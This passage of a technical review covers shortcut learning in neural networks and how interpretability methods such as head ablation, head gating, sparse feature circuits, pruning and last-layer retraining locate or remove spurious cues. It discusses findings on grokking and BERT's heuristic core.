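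Removing the head had no selective effect on diagnosis. In a classifier trained to recognise four chest conditions or their absence, removing it changed 4.9% of predictions for X-rays where the head favoured the corner and 5.2% for the others. Removing two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the text signal when these heads are missing. That is possible, since removing one of two heads that perform the same function can leave every prediction unchanged.

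However, a head can attend to text without the model using that text to make a prediction. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head in a model trained on ordinary photographs, which couldn't have learned that corner text predicts a disease. The head may respond to local contrast in general. Contrast in the corner predicted its behaviour, and it also attended to a plain grey square placed over the text. The tissue texture removed the contrast along with the text, so that experiment can't be used to determine which of the two the head responds to. Testing a pattern with the same contrast but no letters could help distinguish them.

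The three-head ablation is also weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi don't show that the other two heads attend to text. They chose those heads for their narrow attention, and neither put more than about 9% of it on any one patch. After they fine-tuned the whole model on X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images, and they suggest that training reinforced the shortcut. But the overall rate rose by only two images in 200, so training may have left the head unchanged.

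The most useful missing test is to change the text and see whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. If editing the text changed the diagnosis but removing the heads didn't, redundancy would be a good explanation. If editing the text had no effect either, the classifier would have no text shortcut.

Starting from the model's errors avoids much of this uncertainty. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on the Waterbirds images. They calculated how much each head pushed the answer towards the correct bird type. Among images with mismatched backgrounds, they then compared those the model got wrong with those it got right. They treated the heads that stood out in the wrong answers as candidate background heads and replaced those heads' outputs with averages.

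Yeo and colleagues report worst-group gains of more than 50% over other methods that require no training. Their full method also strengthens heads that help recognise the birds, so removing the background heads accounts for only part of the gain. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a simpler test, in which averaging out ten components associated with location but not with birds raised worst-group accuracy in every model tested. Average accuracy across the groups also rose. Unlike the X-ray ablation, these changes improved predictions on the images where the shortcut fails.

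### Learning a gate for every head

Patching requires matched inputs, which are hard to build for tasks such as long mathematical problems. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It freezes the model's weights and trains the gates to make the correct text more probable. Training takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

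A head with an open gate might help or might make no difference. To distinguish these cases, the gates are fitted twice, with a slight pressure towards 1 in one fit and towards 0 in the other.

| Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Facilitating: removing it harms performance |
| Closed | Closed | Interfering: removing it improves performance |
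| Open | Closed | Irrelevant: removing it changes little |

The method uses gradients to search for a useful combination of ablations, and doesn't treat a head's gradient as a measure of its importance. When Nam and colleagues switched heads off in order of their scores, the model's performance fell for facilitating heads, rose for interfering heads and stayed about the same for irrelevant heads.

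Nam and colleagues didn't test shortcuts, but researchers could easily extend the method to them by fitting the gates separately on shortcut-consistent and shortcut-conflicting examples. A shortcut component should be facilitating on the consistent examples and interfering on the conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues also have a contrastive version, which trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one dataset and destroy it on another. They used it to separate following a written instruction from inferring a task from examples. On one task left out of the fitting (turning singular words into plurals), the gates cut accuracy from 98% to zero with instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples.

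Refitting the gates with a different random seed often changed a head's role, even though the model was the same. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits. On grammar tasks, at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if either of two heads is enough, one fit may keep the first and another the second. A single fit could therefore label a backup shortcut head irrelevant, and the shortcut would still work after the other shortcut heads were removed.

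### Removing a spurious cue with sparse features

One head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so removing it can damage more than the shortcut. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each activation into smaller pieces by learning to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these directions, called features. For example, one feature might respond to female pronouns.

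In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier's answers on that data could not show whether it had learned profession or gender.

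To find the features behind the model's predictions, Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. They averaged the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero, then multiplied that average by the change in value. This can be far more accurate than using a single gradient. In the one-neuron network from the first section, removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.675. Gradient times activation gives an estimate of 0.072, while the ten-point average gives 0.77.

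The search returned 67 features. Marks and colleagues inspected the text that activated each one and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means no reliance on gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
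|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is a large improvement, and the method needed no labelled examples that conflicted with the shortcut. It could in principle help with datasets like the COVID-19 X-rays, where such examples don't exist. The gradient-based scores identified 67 features that influenced the classifier, but they didn't distinguish spurious features from the rest, so a person had to. That person judged 55 to be spurious, a high share that is unsurprising because gender predicts every training label.

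The test was also fairly easy, because much of the shortcut was in individual words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing ten features from the model's input layer gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training worked better, at 93.7% and 89.2%. The test therefore doesn't establish that sparse features can remove a shortcut that depends on a more abstract property.

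In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with larger models. They replaced the gradient estimates with sparse regression, which finds a small set of features that together predict the label. They still inspected the features by hand before removing any. Each cell gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

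| Model | Original | Marks and colleagues' method | Same, retrained | Sparse regression | Same, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9%, 24.4% | 88.5%, 76.0% | 93.1%, 89.0% | 90.5%, 75.8% | 94.2%, 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6%, 4.1% | 72.8%, 43.7% | 94.2%, 92.4% | 77.5%, 50.5% | 95.1%, 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8%, 23.4% | 77.1%, 67.9% | 96.0%, 90.3% | 81.5%, 69.8% | 96.9%, 91.5% |

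The two methods were about equally accurate, but the regression ran seven to eight times faster, not counting the manual inspection. In the larger models, removing features made the answers almost independent of gender but raised profession accuracy by only 3 to 11 points. Most of the improvement came from then retraining on the same biased data, because without the gender features the classifier had to fit the labels using profession. A model may therefore still need to learn to use the core feature after a shortcut is removed.

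These methods also gained less over simpler ones in larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, a basic classifier trained on a few sparse features reached 95.0% accuracy overall and 91.0% in the worst group, close to the best result in the table.

### How consistent and specific circuits are

A circuit search that ranks components always puts some at the top, even if they do nothing special for the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this problem in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six ordinary tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and took the top 10% of units as the circuit for each example.

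Consistency measures how much of each example's circuit is covered by the units that appear in at least half of the task's examples. Specificity compares how much accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed with how much it loses when other tasks' circuits are removed. The table gives results for two ways of scoring units. One averages gradients between two inputs, and the other is the relevance method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

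| Unit | Consistency, averaged gradients | Consistency, relevance | Extra loss on own task, averaged gradients | Extra loss on own task, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were stable, but with averaged gradients, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. In one model, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. The components with high gradient-based scores were ones the model needs for almost everything, which is a further reason not to treat such scores as a sign of a shortcut. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific but varied greatly from one example to the next. Sparse features, which Li and Subramani tested in one model,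 behaved much like neurons.

None of these tasks had a planted shortcut, and a spurious cue as simple as an actor's name may have a more distinct circuit. Ablating the heads in the film-review experiment barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names, which is some evidence that the heads are specific to the shortcut. But Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test other tasks, so the heads could also matter for those.

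The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. For heads and MLP layers, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The averaged-gradient circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two research groups could therefore report different circuits for the same shortcut even if neither made a mistake. Comparing how removing each circuit affects the model on consistent and conflicting examples would be more informative than comparing the lists of components.

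## Whether shortcuts and general rules use separate components

Removing a shortcut's components helps only if the general rule can work without them. On one account, the shortcut and the general rule use separate components that compete to determine the answer. On another, the general rule builds on the shortcut's components and depends on their output. The two accounts lead to different predictions about subnetworks, the parts of a network that remain after pruning.

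| | Separate components | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two subnetworks | Little or none | The general rule's subnetwork contains much of the shortcut's |
| Circuit size as generalisation appears | Shrinks, if the new circuit is smaller than the old one | Grows, as the network adds components |
| Removing the shortcut's components | The general rule survives | The general rule fails too |

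### Grokking and competing circuits

The idea of separate, competing circuits comes mainly from research on grokking. A network that groks first gets every training example right while failing on new examples. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples rises fairly suddenly. Researchers have mostly seen this in small networks trained on tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number.

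Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly, but that circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training with weight decay can therefore reduce the total penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

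Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. As an invented example, suppose the generalising circuit needs weights whose squares sum to 5, while the memorising circuit needs 0.01 per training example. For 300 examples, the memorising circuit needs only 3, so the network should memorise. For 1,000 examples it needs 10, so the network should generalise. The critical size, where both circuits need the same amount, is 500 examples.

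Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. Memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but generalising networks did not. When networks that had already grokked were trained further on a small part of the data, their test accuracy fell to nearly zero if that part was below a critical size. The strength of weight decay barely affected this critical size. Near it, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy. The fall in test accuracy is strong support for the explanation because Varma and colleagues predicted it before they observed it. But grokking can also occur without weight decay, so the explanation is incomplete.

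In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 neurons to compute the parity of 3 hidden inputs out of 40, then removed the neurons with the smallest weights until the predictions changed. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, 6 neurons were enough to preserve them in three runs and 8 in the other two. The weights of these neurons grew rapidly around the time of grokking, while those of the other neurons shrank. The subnetworks responsible for the predictions before and after grokking consisted mostly of different neurons.

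A shortcut, however, differs from a memorising circuit because it can handle any number of shortcut-consistent examples with weights of the same size, so more data doesn't make it less efficient. Only memorising the exceptions takes larger weights as the data grows. If 5% of examples conflict with the shortcut, ten times as much data brings ten times as many exceptions, and the core rule might eventually need smaller weights than the shortcut and memorised exceptions combined. If no examples conflict, the efficiency argument doesn't predict a switch to the core rule.

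Sudden generalisation also doesn't prove that one circuit replaced another. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to combine two facts, for example to work out when Barack's wife was born. The networks learned early to find the intermediate person (Michelle) for facts that they had practised combining. Later in training, they began to process other facts through the same path. In one training setup, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, even though the network did not find the intermediate person. These transformers reuse the same weights in every layer, so ordinary transformers, which have separate weights for each layer, may behave differently.

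### Separate neurons in simulated shortcuts

The XOR simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar test the question more directly because they include a planted shortcut. The neurons that learned XOR were separate from those that kept the spurious feature, and more neurons learned XOR when a larger share of the examples conflicted with the shortcut.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found the same division with harder features. In one task, the core feature was the parity of 10 inputs and the spurious feature was the parity of 4 others, and the two agreed in 90% of examples. Almost all the neurons that had learned the spurious feature kept it after other neurons learned the core one.

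This is good evidence that a network can keep a shortcut and a general rule apart, but the simulations made that outcome likely. The two features depended on different inputs, so computing the general rule did not require the spurious one. Most of the networks also had a single hidden layer, in which no hidden neuron receives another's output, so the general rule could not have been built on the shortcut's neurons. Qiu and colleagues report similar behaviour in deeper networks, which makes the architecture a less likely explanation. The theory in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* is not independent support, because its data model was chosen to separate core and spurious features cleanly.

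The XOR task also shows why circuit size is a poor test of whether a shortcut and a general rule use separate components. Two neurons are enough to copy the spurious input to the answer, while the smallest ideal XOR network has four. A network that switched from the shortcut to the XOR rule would therefore need a larger circuit even if the two shared no neurons. Circuits shrink in grokking because memorising many examples takes more neurons than the general rule, but most shortcuts are simpler than the rule that should replace them.

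### The heuristic core

The main evidence for shared components comes from *The Heuristic Core*, in which Adithya Bhaskar, Dan Friedman and Danqi Chen pruned a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. They trained a mask to remove attention heads and MLP layers while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. They used mean ablation, repeated the pruning with 12 random seeds and measured generalisation on the HANS test set.

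With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks were within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their generalisation to HANS varied far more. HANS includes pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The full model scored 33.0%, so pruning sometimes improved generalisation. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% on these pairs scored 19.5% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% on the first type and 41.4% on the second.

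With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the conflicting HANS pairs. Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork at both levels of pruning, and the same nine appeared in subnetworks taken from the model before it began to generalise. Bhaskar and colleagues call them the heuristic core. They calculate that 12 random subnetworks of the smaller size would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. That comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because the subnetworks were all chosen to preserve the same predictions on the same data, so any head that matters for MNLI would tend to survive.

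Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, so they look like detectors of word overlap. The other five mostly attend to neighbouring tokens or to the token that separates the sentences.

The table shows accuracy after removing each head from the full model. Head 4.0 is head 0 in layer 4. In all four HANS columns, the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Head removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Added prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
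|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| Average head outside the core | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| 2.3 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.3% | 28.8% | 28.9% |
| 2.5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| 3.7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 3.11 | 83.5% | 81.8% | 70.1% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
| 4.0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| 8.2 | 83.7% | 84.5% | 69.5% | 31.6% | 27.5% |
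| 8.11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| 9.9 | 83.4% | 87.7% | 74.2% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| 10.10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing head 4.0 lowered the model's score by 41 points on swapped sentences and by less than 1 point on MNLI. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model generalises by adding heads that use the core's output, so removing the core would make the model less robust.

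The results for the three early heads support only part of this account. Without them, the model scored 3.6% on swapped sentences, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was answering "implied" almost every time. The shortcut therefore still worked. The low score is strong evidence that the general rule needs these heads, but weak evidence that they implement the shortcut.

Two later heads look more like shortcut components. Removing head 8.11 lowered MNLI accuracy by 2.3 points and raised accuracy on all four HANS subsets tested. Removing head 10.10 had a similar effect on the two subsets with embedded clauses. The heuristic core may therefore include both heads that the general rule depends on and heads that interfere with it. Measuring the effect of removing each head on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer would help to tell them apart.

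Bhaskar and colleagues also measured the smallest subnetwork that came within 3 points of the full model's accuracy. On MNLI its size stayed about the same during training, but on HANS it grew sharply as the model began to generalise. This growth is the reverse of what happens in grokking, and it fits the idea that the model generalises by adding heads. It would also fit the idea that shortcuts and general rules use separate components, because a small subnetwork can match a model that nearly always outputs "implied".

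RoBERTa gave similar results with smaller effects. It had 11 shared heads, and the largest drop from removing one was 19 points. GPT-2's results were more mixed. Removing head 5.5 raised accuracy by 10 points on conflicting pairs with "if" and lowered it by 4 points on consistent pairs with "since". Removing head 1.0 or 4.9 did the opposite. These heads could implement opposing shortcuts, or they could just make the model more or less likely to answer "implied".

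### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalise differently, and the evidence from larger models is indirect. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied models of up to about 7 billion parameters that complete balanced parentheses, and attributes their errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. It lists 22 attention heads in GPT-2 Large that generalise to at least one version of the task, but only four of them generalise to two. This suggests that many partial mechanisms coexist, though the lists don't show whether the sound ones depend on the faulty ones.

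Shared heads may also be unrelated to any shortcut. Of the 17 components that Li and Subramani found in all six task circuits of Llama-3.2-3B, three were attention heads. One attended mainly to the token marking the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Some heads in BERT's heuristic core could be similarly general-purpose.

In other cases, the unwanted behaviour depends on the general rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. At first the network gave the correct sums even for the mislabelled examples, and it memorised the wrong answers only later. In a second task, which required combining two facts, the circuit for general reasoning appeared to lie inside the circuit for memorised answers. Erasing the intermediate fact harmed both reasoning and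 recall of the memorised answers, although recall did not logically require that fact.

If memorised answers build on the general rule, the reverse of the heuristic core, it may be possible to remove them without damaging the rule. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) suggests that this is difficult in language models. Models trained with restricted gradients to force repeated text into its own neurons generalised significantly worse, and removing those neurons still damaged the models. Maini and colleagues had more success with image classifiers, where switching off image-specific channels raised test accuracy.

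### Retraining the last layer

A shortcut can also be weakened without removing any components. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting, which freezes all of a trained network except its last layer and retrains that layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. This matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks. The networks had already learned the core features, and much of their reliance on the shortcut came from how the last layer weighted the features it received.

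Qiu and colleagues found that retraining works mainly by shrinking the last-layer weights on the spurious subnetwork. But the success of retraining doesn't prove that shortcuts and general rules use separate components. Suppose one neuron outputs bird + background and another outputs background alone. Weights of 1 and −1 cancel the background and leave the bird, even though the first neuron carries both. Removing the second neuron would make the result depend on the background again.

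Later work found that the data used for retraining matter more than the procedure. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and retraining data. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the training data. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a network trained from the start on equally balanced data, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

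Hill and colleagues attribute most of the gains earlier reported from retraining on unbalanced data to hidden balancing, such as giving more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. Those gains had suggested that retraining itself removes bias. Hill and colleagues first suspected that fresh examples led to a better decision boundary, but their measurements did not support this. On MNLI, where the classes were already balanced, ordinary training beat every retrained version in their comparison of standard methods.

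Retraining needs examples that conflict with the shortcut, and the COVID-19 datasets with one source for each label had none. It also can't recover a core feature that the network never learned. It may also struggle with mixed neurons. Le and colleagues found neurons that respond to both the coloured patch and the skin lesion, and retraining can separate the two features only if other neurons respond to them in different proportions.

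When shortcuts and general rules share components, retraining the last layer is safer than ablation. Retraining changes only how the final features affect the answer, so a general rule that uses the shortcut's feature in an early layer can still use it.

### Whether the general rule needs the shortcut's feature

The two accounts may each be right for different tasks. Which one applies probably depends on whether the general rule takes the shortcut's feature as an input.

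Suppose a model judges whether one sentence implies another. Its score for "implied" starts at −3, and it answers "implied" if the final score is positive. One component adds 4 if it detects word overlap between the sentences. A second component adds 6 if the first detects overlap and the shared words also play the same roles in both sentences.

| Sentence pair | Correct answer | Intact score | Overlap component removed | Only its direct route to the answer removed |
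|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, same roles | Implied | 7 | −3 (wrong) | 3 |
| Same words, swapped roles | Not implied | 1 (wrong) | −3 | −3 |
| Different words | Not implied | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Removing the overlap component lowers accuracy on consistent pairs and raises it on conflicting ones, which is the usual sign of a shortcut component. But removing it also destroys the general rule, and the model then answers "not implied" to every pair. Blocking only the direct route removes the shortcut and keeps the rule. Testing on consistent and conflicting examples can therefore identify a component that carries a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether removing that component would also destroy the general rule.

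The shortcut and the general rule probably both use word overlap in real models too. To work out who paid whom, a model must match the words in the two sentences before it can compare their roles. The damage from removing BERT's early heads is consistent with this. Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads, so their experiment can't show whether blocking particular routes would have worked better.

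The parity task is a mixed case because the general rule depends on whether every number, including the largest, is odd or even, but not on which number is the largest. It should therefore be safe to remove a component that only finds the largest number, but not one that detects whether a number is odd or even. A head can also change roles during training, as heads in the two-layer parity networks appeared to do, so an ablation result may hold only for the stage of training at which it was measured.

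Removing shortcut components is most promising when the shortcut relies on image backgrounds. A bird's species doesn't depend on what is behind it, and Kirichenko and colleagues' networks could recognise most birds against a plain grey background. However, early channels that detect edges or colours probably help the network recognise both birds and backgrounds, so later components are better candidates for removal.

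The staircase functions that Qiu and colleagues used could provide a direct test. In one version of the task, a network receives three inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. *x*₁ alone matches the label for 75% of inputs, but the full rule also needs *x*₁. A second version could add a fourth input that matches the label equally often but isn't part of the rule. If what matters is whether the general rule depends on the shortcut's input, removing the neurons that carry the shortcut should reduce a trained network to guessing in the first version but leave the general rule working in the second.
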